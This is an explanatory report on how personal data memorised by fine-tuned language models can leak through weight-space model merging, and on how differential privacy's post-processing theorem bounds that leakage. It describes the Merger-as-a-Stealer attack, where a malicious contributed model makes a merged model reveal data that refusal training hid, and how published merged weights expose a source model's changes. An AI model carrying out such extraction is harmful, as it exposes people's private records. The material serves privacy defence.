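# Differential privacy's post-processing theorem and the extraction of personal data from merged language models

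## How can personal data pass from a training set into a merged language model?

Model merging combines the skills of several specialised language models in one model by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that define them, without further training. If one of the original models learned from text about real people, the merged model may reproduce some of that text. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record would barely change the odds of any outcome of training. Its post-processing theorem extends the guarantee to anything later computed from the trained model, including a merge, provided the computation does not use the training data again. How much the theorem protects the people in the data depends on how the original models were trained and how a record ends up in a model's weights.

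### From a training file to a model's answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, calls the number that represents a connection's strength a weight. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Developers usually train a model in stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad language ability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as one clinic's notes, that the developer has chosen for a particular purpose.

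For most language models the task in pre-training is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training lowers the loss, the negative logarithm of this product, over the texts in the training set. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the ideal solution to this task is therefore to memorise which token follows every stretch of training text.

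Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a base model on its appointment notes, which include the line "Call Mirela Tansk back on 555-0142" (the person and number are invented). The base model was not trained on this line. If it gives each of the last four digits a probability of 0.1, the correct ending has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of about 9.2. Each pass over the notes adjusts the weights to make the correct digits slightly more likely. If each correct digit has a probability of 0.9 after several passes, the ending has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a loss of 0.42. Anyone who types "Call Mirela Tansk back on 555-" will then get "0142" about two times in three.

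The line in the clinic's file is personally identifiable information (PII). The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *personally identifiable information*, covers information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or together with other information "linked or linkable" to that person. The linking matters here, since 555-0142 by itself is just a number, and what the model has picked up is the pairing with a name. Memorisation is the storing of particular training text in the weights so that the model can reproduce it. Extraction is the recovery of that text by someone who queries the model or inspects its weights. (A weaker attack, membership inference, only tries to decide whether a given record was in the training data.)

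Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They generated a large amount of text with the model and picked out passages to which it assigned an unusually high probability, for instance compared with a second model. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training text. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

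More recent work tests whether a model can complete a known document. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 500 documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, each containing a real email address or phone number. Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, generated 32 continuations of the text just before each identifier. A document counted as leaked only if at least one continuation contained the exact identifier and the model did not also produce it after an unrelated prompt. By that test, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 5.6% for a smaller Pythia model with 410 million weights.

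An attacker is much more likely to extract personal data by sampling many continuations. If a model gives the right ending with probability p each time, at least one of n independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a number that appears in 5% of answers will appear at least once in 32 tries about 81% of the time.

But leaks are easy to overcount, because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something shaped like one, whether or not the address exists, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes. If the clinic's model answers 555-0187, it has not leaked Mirela Tansk's number. The same paper therefore checked every string against the training data. In its experiments, prompting GPT-J-6B, another open model, 5,000 times with an empty email header produced an average of 374 distinct addresses that occur in the emails of the defunct energy company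 Enron, which are part of the model's training data. So an attacker does not always need to know the text around a record.

A second kind of overcounting, which is harder to spot, comes from identifiers that a model can guess from the prompt. For example, it can guess an address such as mirela.tansk@ followed by the clinic's domain from the person's name, without memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each identifier the prompt already revealed, across 32 languages. Their largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. On average, the prompt contained a matching run of characters 90% as long as the address when the model got the address right, and 50% as long when it got it wrong. Many of the phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax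 number. When the researchers removed such cases, recovery fell to almost nothing, and they conclude that guessing explains most reported leakage of PII better than memorisation does.

That conclusion probably goes too far as a general rule, though it weakens Maricato's headline figure. His control catches strings that the model writes everywhere, but by itself it doesn't catch an address that can be guessed from a name in the preceding line. However, 19 of the 200 phone numbers he tried leaked, out of 83 leaks in total, and a name is little help in guessing a phone number. The two studies also used different models and training corpora, so some of the gap between their results may be real.

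Both looked at pre-training, but the models that people merge are mostly fine-tuned, and Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) found in *PII-Scope* that fine-tuned models leak PII more readily than pretrained ones. How much they leak depends a good deal on the conditions. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, on 10,000 Enron emails. When given the same emails with the addresses blanked out, the model restored 40.5% of the addresses exactly. Wang and Asokan had deliberately trained it on the data five times so that there would be memorisation to measure.

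In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results from German hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans, a task that doesn't require patients' names, and then tried to recover each name from the preceding text and the name's first character. In a model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, although the number of distinct names recovered stayed at 15. In a model with 8 billion weights, it reduced correct completions from 83 to 48. Fine-tuning on personal records can therefore store them in a model, but how many it stores depends on the model, the task and the number of passes over the training data.

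### Teaching the model to refuse

The clinic would not want its model to output phone numbers, so it might add another round of training, usually called alignment. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the others. Another is direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Szep and colleagues built such pairs from their own training data. The rejected text contained the personal details, and the preferred text was the same passage with the details masked. For the clinic, the rejected text would end in "555-0142" and the preferred one in a blank. A few thousand pairs were enough for a dataset of about 26,000 hospital records.

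After this training, the model politely refuses a request for Mirela Tansk's number. Here, an "aligned" model is one whose developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, including requests for personal data. The training changes which responses the model is likely to give, and the developer judges success by looking at the model's outputs. This report later considers whether the training also removes the stored number from the weights.

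### Merging by arithmetic

Now suppose the clinic wants its model to handle insurance forms as well, and somebody else has already fine-tuned the same base model to do that. Retraining on both datasets would take computing power and would need both parties to share their data. Merging needs only the weights. The usual recipe comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, which leaves a list of the changes that fine-tuning made. They then scale the changes from each model and add them all back to the base:

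merged weights = base weights + Σ λᵢ × (model i − base)

Here λᵢ is the merging weight of model i, and the sum runs over all the models in the merge.

Take models with just two weights each. The base is (1, 2). The clinic's model is (2, 1), so its change from the base is (+1, −1). The insurance model is (1, 4), a change of (0, +2). With merging weights of 0.8 for the clinic and 0.2 for the insurer, the calculation runs:

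first weight: 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8

second weight: 2 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = 1.6

The merged model is (1.8, 1.6). The merging weights, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1, so this equals the weighted average of the two fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning the insurance model did not change the first weight, so four fifths of the clinic's change remains there. In the second weight, the two changes have opposite signs and partly cancel. With a single model and a merging weight of 1, the formula returns that model.

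Spherical interpolation is a common alternative to averaging when merging two models. Averaging tends to shrink the overall magnitude of the weights, and spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along an arc between the two lists of weights instead of a straight line.

Two networks can be merged only if they have the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. In practice they also need the same base model, and Song and Zheng (2026) give two reasons in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. First, the units inside a network can sit in any order without changing what it computes, so the tenth unit of a layer may compute unrelated things in two networks with separate origins, and averaging them produces nonsense. Fine-tuning from a common base keeps the units aligned. Second, small changes from a shared base leave the models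 close together, which limits how much averaging can raise the loss. For a loss function whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, the loss of the half-and-half average exceeds the mean of the two models' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them.

Under those conditions, merging keeps much of what fine-tuning added. Ilharco and colleagues combined pairs of fine-tuned image classifiers, and the merged models averaged 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialists. With eight tasks in one model, the best result was still 91.2%. The method is designed to retain what fine-tuning added, so it might retain personal data too. The formula scales every change that the clinic's fine-tuning made, including any that help to store a phone number. The merged model will not necessarily complete "555-" with "0142" as often as before, though. The probability of an answer is a complicated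 function of all the weights, so a merging weight of 0.8 does not mean 80% of the leakage, and the actual amount has to be tested.

### Who takes part, and what each can see

The clinic owns the source model, which was trained on private data. The insurer is the contributor, and its model is the contributed model. A third party can merge the models and a fourth can query the result, but one person often plays several of these roles. The contributor may be a stranger to everyone else. For example, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 checkpoints compatible with their own language model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

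*Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by one of the participants in a model merge. A trusted third party collects the participants' models, merges them and lets the participants use the result only by sending it questions and receiving answers. The attacker contributes a malicious model and later queries the merged one. The attacker knows the base model and the name of a person in the source model's training data, but has never seen the source model or its training file.

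Such an attacker has black-box access to the merged model, meaning they can only query it. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees token probabilities as well as text, while Maricato used only sampled text. White-box access is stronger. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) reserves the term for full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and would call someone who knows the weights but not the data a gray-box attacker. Writers on language models often use "white-box" for anyone who has the weights, which is the more useful sense for merging. Someone with the weights can run every query that a black-box user can, and can also inspect, fine-tune or merge the model.

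Whoever performs the merge necessarily has white-box access to the source model. Publishing the merged weights can extend that access to others, because a contributor who knows the base model, the merging weights and their own model can subtract their share from the merged change and divide by the source's merging weight. In the example, the insurer subtracts its contribution of (0, 0.4) from the merged change of (0.8, −0.4), divides the result by 0.8 and gets (1, −1), which is exactly the clinic's change. This is a good reason for the third party in Lu and colleagues' set-up to provide only the model's answers, not its weights.

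Lu and colleagues got merged models to disclose personal data that the source models had refused to disclose. This result seems to conflict with the post-processing theorem, under which computation on a privately trained model cannot increase what it leaks if the computation does not use the private data. Merging appears to meet that condition because its formula uses only the models' weights.

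## What does the post-processing theorem say, and when does it cover a merge?

Whether merged models can leak private data despite the theorem depends on what "privately trained" means. The phrase describes a model's training process, which nobody can verify from the model's answers or even its weights.

### A property of the training procedure

Training involves chance. For instance, the order of the examples is usually random, so two runs on the same file end with different weights. A training procedure M and a dataset D therefore give a probability distribution over possible weights. Differential privacy compares this distribution with the one for a neighbouring dataset D′, which differs from D in one record. For the clinic, D could be its full file of appointment notes and D′ the same file without the line about Mirela Tansk. (Some authors replace the record instead of removing it. Replacing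 is a removal followed by an addition, so it can at most double ε when δ is zero.)

The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the version with δ = 0 in 2006, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, for a trusted server that adds random noise to its answers about a database. For a language model, S could be the set of all weights that make the model complete "555-" with "0142" more than half the time. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so the probability of that outcome with Mirela Tansk's line included is at most 1.11 times the probability without it, plus δ. The factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5.

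The term δ allows for outcomes that exceed the e^ε limit, and the same δ can permit very different failures. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that privacy may weaken gradually, or a record may be completely exposed with probability δ. Wu (2021), in *Properties of Differential Privacy*, gives the extreme example of a procedure that publishes each person's record in full with probability δ. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet with 10,000 records and δ = 0.001 it publishes about ten of them. The usual advice is therefore to make δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

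The definition is also demanding because it must hold even against an attacker who knows every record except one. Researchers have tried to relax this condition, but Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) prove in *Differential privacy from axioms* that any measure of privacy meeting four basic requirements is equivalent to differential privacy, up to polynomial factors in the amount of data needed. One requirement is that the privacy loss from repeated analyses grows more slowly than their number.

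The datasets in the definition are fixed, and the probabilities come only from M's random choices. A finished set of weights therefore has no ε of its own, and a private procedure and a non-private one could even produce identical weights. A procedure that ignores the clinic's file and picks all the weights at random has ε = 0, even if the resulting model happens to complete "555-" with "0142". An ordinary training run might produce a model that never discloses anything in testing and still have no useful guarantee. "Private model" is shorthand for the output of a private procedure, and anyone who downloads such a model has to rely on the developer's account of how they trained it.

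Randomised response is a much simpler private procedure than training, and the lecture notes *Introduction to Differential Privacy* use it as their first example. A patient asked an embarrassing yes/no question flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient whose true answer is yes therefore reports "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one whose true answer is no reports "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for a reported "no", so the procedure is differentially private with e^ε = 3, or ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0.

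### How DP-SGD meets the definition

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a small random batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. Training averages these gradients and moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the average. An unusual record, such as the only note with a particular phone number, can have a very large gradient and so change the weights in a distinctive way.

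*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced DP-SGD, which limits that mark and then blurs it. Each training step runs as follows, in the notation of Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Priv Pruning*:

1. Draw a random batch of about m examples and compute the gradient gᵢ of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing it with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length.
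3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC/m to every coordinate.
4. Move the weights against the noisy average.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is. Adding or removing one record can now change the sum of the gradients by at most 1 in length, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the record was included. Without noise, someone who knew all the other records could subtract their gradients from the sum and recover the remaining gradient. Clipping is also necessary, because a large enough gradient would otherwise stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

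Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses the data again. Composition is the rule for adding up the privacy loss from these steps. Suppose one computation on the data is private with ε₁ and another with ε₂, where the second may depend on the result of the first. The probability of results a₁ and a₂ is Pr(a₁) × Pr(a₂ | a₁). Changing one record multiplies the first factor by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it multiplies their product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The ε values therefore add up, as do any δ values.

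Simple addition overstates the cost of a long run. One thousand steps with ε = 0.01 each would add up to ε = 10. Mironov quotes a sharper formula for k such steps, at the price of an extra δ′:

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ′ = 0.00001 this gives about 1.6. The gap arises because the random losses from separate steps partly cancel, making a total near the maximum very unlikely. DP-SGD software uses even tighter methods called privacy accountants, which also account for each record being absent from most batches. According to *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), the accountant in the original DP-SGD paper made it possible to prove values of ε below 10 for an algorithm whose earlier analysis gave weaker bounds.

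The total covers everything that the steps release, so it holds even for someone who sees all the noisy gradients. DP-SGD calculates the final weights from only these gradients and the starting weights. *Adversary Instantiation* makes the same point about each step, explaining that once a gradient is private, applying it to the model is post-processing. DP-SGD therefore already relies on the theorem during training, before any merge.

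### The theorem and its proof

The standard text is *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) by Dwork and Roth. In the notation used here, the theorem is:

If M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and g is any function of M's output, deterministic or randomised, then the combined procedure g(M(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

The function g may use public information and fresh random numbers, but not the private data. *Fast-MWEM* (2026) calls such a g a "data-independent function".

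The proof is short. Suppose first that g is deterministic, and choose any set S of final outcomes. Let T be the set of all weights that g turns into a member of S, which mathematicians call the preimage of S. Then g(M(D)) is in S exactly when M(D) is in T. Since the definition holds for every set of outcomes, it holds for T:

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

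The two-weight merge from the previous section gives an example of a preimage. The base model's first weight was 1, the insurer had left it unchanged, and the clinic's merging weight was 0.8. If w is the first weight of the clinic's model, the merged model's first weight is 1 + 0.8(w − 1), which exceeds 1.8 exactly when w exceeds 2. Any event in the merged model corresponds in this way to an event in the source model, and the source model's guarantee covers that event.

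If g is randomised, we can put all its random choices into one variable R, drawn independently of the data and of M's randomness. For each fixed value r of R, g is deterministic, so the inequality above holds. Averaging both sides over R gives the inequality for the randomised g, with the same e^ε and δ because neither depends on r.

The proof also shows why g must not depend on the private data. It uses the same preimage T for D and D′. If g changed with the dataset, the proof would have two preimages, T and T′, and the definition does not relate Pr[M(D) ∈ T] to Pr[M(D′) ∈ T′].

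Randomised response gives a concrete limit. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the patient's true answer is yes or no, and an attacker sees only the reported answer. Simply believing the report is right 3/4 of the time. Could a cleverer computation do better? Let p be the probability that the attacker guesses "yes" when the truth is yes, and q the probability of guessing "yes" when it is no. The attacker's accuracy A is then (p + 1 − q)/2. By the theorem, the guess is itself private with e^ε = 3, so

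p ≤ 3q and 1 − q ≤ 3(1 − p)

Adding these gives 2A ≤ 3(2 − 2A), so A ≤ 3/4. An attacker can't do better than believing the report, regardless of computing power and whether they use a lookup table or a language model.

The same limit follows from another form of the guarantee, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019) develop in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. They describe an attacker testing which of two neighbouring datasets went into a procedure. A trade-off function gives the lowest possible rate of misses for each rate of false alarms α. For an (ε, δ)-private procedure, the miss rate is at least

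max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}

With ε = ln 3, δ = 0 and a false alarm rate of 1/4, the attacker must miss at least 1/4 of the time, which again means 3/4 accuracy. Post-processing cannot lower this curve. Mironov's version, Rényi differential privacy, limits the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between the distributions of M(D) and M(D′), and processing both outputs in the same way cannot increase it. Each version is a form of the data processing inequality from information theory: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. Dong and colleagues also cite a converse by the statistician David Blackwell. If one pair of distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false alarm rate, some randomised computation turns the easier pair into the harder one.

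Post-processing can also improve a guarantee. A function that ignores its input and always prints "hello" has ε = 0. Less trivially, *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing* (2025) describes a way to reduce δ to zero by accepting a somewhat larger ε.

### A merge as post-processing

Suppose the clinic trains its model on its notes with DP-SGD, and the base model, the insurer's model and the merging weights are all fixed without reference to those notes. The merged model is then a function of the clinic's weights alone, so it has the clinic's ε and δ with respect to the clinic's records. This holds for any merging weight, and also for spherical interpolation or any other rule that uses only the models' weights. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, where they train several task models privately and average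 them. Any later use of the merged model, including fine-tuning it on other data, is also post-processing.

Prompting the model also doesn't increase ε, whether it is done once or 5,000 times, because the model computes its answers from finished weights without using the training records again. A conventional private database uses the records for every answer, so the ε values add up.

The theorem applies even if the insurer is dishonest, because it holds for every function g, including the worst one an attacker can construct. Suppose the insurer builds its model to undo refusals and make the merged model recite phone numbers. If it did so without using the clinic's notes, its model is a constant in the merging formula. If it first obtained the clinic's weights and designed its model around them, its model would be a function of those weights, and the merge would still be post-processing.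 The same would be true if it trained its model on text that the clinic's private model had generated. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the insurer either. Dwork and Roth note that almost all the algorithms in their book keep their guarantees against adversaries who have it.

The guarantee limits the difference that the clinic's record of a person makes. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes the guarantee as holding whatever other knowledge is available, now or in the future. For example, the insurer might have found Mirela Tansk's number in a phone directory and trained its model to repeat it. The merged model would then print her number, but it would do so whether or not the clinic had her in its file, so the clinic's guarantee is intact.

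For the same reason, the theorem permits a merged model to disclose a number more often than the source model did. Suppose the source model nearly always refuses, and a malicious merge makes it answer. If ε is 1 and the merged model prints "0142" with probability 1 in 1,000, then the same merge applied to a model trained without Mirela Tansk's line would print it with probability at least about 1 in 2,700, ignoring δ. These probabilities cover the randomness of training as well as of the answer. The merge may therefore reveal more of what the weights contain, but only within the limit that already applied to the weights.

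The attack by Lu and colleagues does not contradict the theorem, which preserves a guarantee that a source model already has. Their source models had learned to refuse requests, but refusal training does not provide a useful ε, so there was no guarantee to preserve.

### When a merge uses the private data again

Whoever merges the models has to choose the merging weights, often by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on some validation data. If the clinic's notes serve as that data, the choice depends on them. Anyone who knows the base model and the clinic's model can work out from the first weight of the merged model (1.8, 1.6) that the clinic's merging weight was 0.8. Suppose 0.8 narrowly beat 0.7 but would have lost if Mirela Tansk's note had not been in the validation data. For these particular models, the outcome "0.8" then has probability 1 with her note and 0 without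 it, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1.

In practice the leak may be tiny. A choice among nine values reveals at most about 3.2 bits, while a random four-digit number contains about 13.3. But the theorem no longer limits the leak, and a rule that tunes a separate merging weight for every layer could reveal much more.

If the clinic tunes on different notes from those it trained on, the training records remain covered, because with the validation notes held fixed the choice is a function of the private model. The people in the validation notes, however, have no guarantee. Tuning on public or invented notes avoids the problem. The clinic could also add noise to the validation scores and count the added privacy loss by composition. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the losses on private tasks out of the merging rule and using them only to evaluate a merge. Some other rules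 are harder to make safe because they scale each weight by its importance to a task, which developers usually estimate from the task's own data.

A contributed model may also have been trained on the private data. Wu describes two hospitals with overlapping patient records, each of which publishes the output of its own private algorithm. Anyone who sees both outputs has two sources of information about each shared patient. Likewise, if the clinic and the insurer trained on the same records, removing Mirela Tansk's line changes both models, so the insurer's model is no longer a constant in the formula. Composition still limits the total privacy loss if both trained with differential privacy. With ε = 2 for the clinic and ε = 3 for the insurer, the merged model has ε = 5 for the shared records.

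If the two datasets have no records in common, each record affects only one of the models. Liu and colleagues then take the largest ε among the models as the guarantee for the whole merge, which here would be 3. This condition is hard to check when the parties can't see each other's data, and a patient of the clinic may well also be a customer of the insurer. For someone in both datasets, the cautious guarantee is the sum of the models' ε values. If the insurer trained on the shared records without differential privacy, that sum is infinite. Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026), in *Differentially Private Model Merging*, likewise treat a non-private model as one whose ε goes to infinity. A later section covers what can be done with such mixtures.

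The easiest mistake to make is probably in alignment. Suppose the clinic has trained its model with DP-SGD and then wants it to refuse requests for phone numbers. Like Szep and colleagues, it builds the preference pairs from its own training records. If it trains on these pairs without clipping or noise, the model's weights now depend on "0142" in a way that the original ε doesn't cover. The alignment step was meant to protect that phone number, but the whole procedure no longer has a useful privacy guarantee. A merge is still a function of the model's weights, but it has no useful guarantee to preserve.

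The clinic can write the pairs about invented patients, which makes alignment post-processing and adds no privacy loss, or it can run the alignment stage with DP-SGD too and add up the privacy losses of both stages. The same test applies to smaller changes to the training procedure. Liu and colleagues compute two gradients per step instead of one, and they count the privacy loss from both. They also pull the weights towards the public base model at each step, which adds no privacy loss because it uses only the current weights and the base model. Wei and colleagues skip the update for parts of the network where the gradient looks too weak. They judge this after adding noise to the gradient, so the choice is post-processing. If they judged it before adding the noise, they would also have to count the privacy loss from the choice.

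Changing the order of the stages doesn't help. If the clinic aligned the model on its real notes first and ran DP-SGD afterwards, DP-SGD would start from weights that already depended on the notes, and its ε would cover only what DP-SGD added.

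## If the source model is private, how far is extraction limited?

Suppose the clinic has avoided these mistakes, so its model comes with a valid ε and δ. An attacker who wants Mirela Tansk's phone number might still get it, because anyone can guess a phone number without a model. Differential privacy can only limit how much the model improves the guess.

### From the definition to a limit on extraction

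The baseline κ is the chance of guessing the secret correctly without using the model trained on it. If the attacker knows all but the last four digits of the number, and those four are random, κ is 1 in 10,000. The attacker may know much more, including every other record in the clinic's file, and κ must be calculated given all of that knowledge.

A limit then follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let z be the secret, D the clinic's file, and D′ the same file without the record that contains z. An attack is any computation that turns a model into a guess, and S is the set of models for which that guess is z. For this S, the definition gives

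Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left-hand side is the probability that the attack finds the secret. On the right, the same attack runs on a model trained without the record, so its guess can't depend on z. Averaged over the possible values of z, such a guess is right with probability at most κ. Therefore

success ≤ e^ε κ + δ

For a random nine-digit identity number, κ is 10⁻⁹. Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁸ about 2,981, the first term is about 7 in a billion at ε = 2 and 3 in a million at ε = 8. These figures are averages over the possible secrets and the random choices in training, so one training run could still store a number that almost every other run would not.

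Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, introduced this way of measuring the risk and proved the bound e^ε κ for δ = 0. They wanted to explain why their attack, which could reconstruct training images from an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, failed on privately trained ones even when ε was large. At strong privacy levels, the attack produced realistic pictures of the wrong digit. An attacker who has to reconstruct a whole image starts from a tiny κ, so the bound can be small even when e^ε is large. In membership inference, a coin flip is already right half the time, so the common rule of thumb that differential privacy protects people only if ε is a small constant is reasonable there.

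### A sharper limit for guessable secrets

The simple bound isn't useful when κ is large. Suppose the attacker can guess a patient's email address 30% of the time from the patient's name and employer. At ε = 2, the bound e^ε κ is 2.2, which doesn't limit extraction because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

A better limit comes from applying the definition to failures, with the two datasets swapped. Take δ = 0. Without the record, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − κ, and this can be at most e^ε times its probability of failing with the record. So with the record it must still fail with probability at least e^(−ε)(1 − κ). Both limits hold, which gives

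success ≤ min{e^ε κ, 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ)}

For the email address, the second expression is 1 − 0.135 × 0.7, or about 90%. The guarantee therefore allows the attacker's success rate to rise from 30% to about 90%, which is very little protection. At ε = 2, the second expression is smaller than the first whenever κ is above about 12%.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove the general form of the bound for language models, which is 1 − f(κ). Here f is the trade-off function from the previous section, which gives the lowest possible miss rate for a given false alarm rate. A correct guess serves as an alarm that the record was in the training data. The guess is correct with probability at most κ on a model trained without the record, so it must be wrong with probability at least f(κ) on a model trained with it. The proof lets the attacker send any number of prompts,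 choosing each one based on earlier answers, and also covers attackers who have the weights. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, had already shown that the same expression covers all three risks in their title.

No proof that relies on the privacy guarantee alone can lower the limit further, because Che and colleagues construct a private procedure that reaches it. Suppose the secret is one of ten equally likely values and the attacker may name three of them, so κ is 0.3. At ε = 2, the procedure publishes a set of three values. With probability 0.865 it picks a random set that includes the secret, and otherwise it picks any three at random. An attacker who copies the published set succeeds with probability 0.865 + 0.135 × 0.3, which is again about 90%. A similar construction works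 for any m guesses among N equally likely values, and the fractions m/N can approximate any κ as closely as needed. Nobody would train a language model this way, and the construction proves only that some procedure with the same ε allows this much extraction.

The limit also depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. These results assume that neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) quote a different bound from earlier work, e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/κ) + δ, which would give 76% for the email address instead of 90%. That formula suits guarantees defined by replacing one record with another. In the randomised response example, the patient's "yes" is replaced with a "no", and with κ = 1/2 and e^ε = 3 the formula gives 3/4, the accuracy limit found earlier. The formula is not a reliable limit for guarantees about adding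 and removing records, because the three-value procedure exceeds it.

### How unpredictable a secret has to be

An attacker can often try more than one guess, for example by ringing all 32 numbers on a list of candidates. Che and colleagues therefore give the attacker a list budget m. The attacker can send any number of prompts but must end with a list of at most m candidates, and the attack succeeds if the secret is on the list. The baseline κ becomes the combined probability of the m most likely values. For a secret of four random digits, a list of 32 candidates makes κ 0.32% and raises the limit at ε = 2 from 0.07% for a single guess to 2.4%.

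To apply the limit without working out κ for every list, Che and colleagues use min-entropy. If the likeliest value of a secret has probability p, its min-entropy is H = −log₂ p bits. No list of m values can have a combined probability above m × 2^(−H), so for δ = 0 the risk stays at or below a chosen level τ if e^ε × m × 2^(−H) ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives

H ≥ ε log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

Suppose the clinic will accept a 1% risk from an attacker with one guess. At ε = 2 the secret must have about 9.5 bits (2.9 + 6.6), and at ε = 8 about 18.2. Four random digits have 13.3 bits, which is enough only at ε = 2, while nine have 29.9, which is enough at both. Each extra unit of ε raises the requirement by 1.44 bits, and each doubling of the attacker's list of guesses raises it by one. For any secret that meets the condition, the risk stays within the accepted level. If all the secret's values are equally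 likely and τ is at most one half, the condition is also necessary, in the sense that some ε-private procedure would exceed the accepted risk for a secret with fewer bits.

Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value, so it can be much lower than the average unpredictability. If one patient in 20 gives the clinic's number as a contact, the min-entropy of a patient's contact number is at most 4.3 bits, however random the other numbers are.

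Real identifiers are also less random than their length implies. For example, many national identity numbers contain a date of birth. If the attacker knows the date and it accounts for six of the nine digits, κ rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The table gives the limits for a single guess with δ = 0.

| Secret | Baseline κ | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine random digits | 10⁻⁹ | 7 in a billion | 3 in a million |
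| Four random digits | 0.01% | 0.07% | 30% |
| Nine digits, six of them known | 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.97% |
| Email address guessable 30% of the time | 30% | 90% | 99.98% |

The limit on extraction depends on which part of the record the attacker wants. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car. The chance of guessing every pixel is practically zero, but an attacker who only wants the four digits on the licence plate has 10,000 possibilities to try. Likewise, the clinic can't rely on the length of its appointment notes if everything in a note except the part the attacker wants is predictable or already public.

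Che and colleagues tested how guessability affects extraction. They used a simple private procedure that released noisy counts of secrets at ε = 1, and gave an attacker four guesses. The attacker recovered a secret with 2.5 bits of min-entropy 41% of the time. The privacy guarantee allowed up to 76%, because the four most likely values already had a combined probability of 35.5%. The same release limited recovery of a random 10-bit secret to about 1%. An auditor who saw only the 41% recovery rate might wrongly conclude that the privacy guarantee was false.

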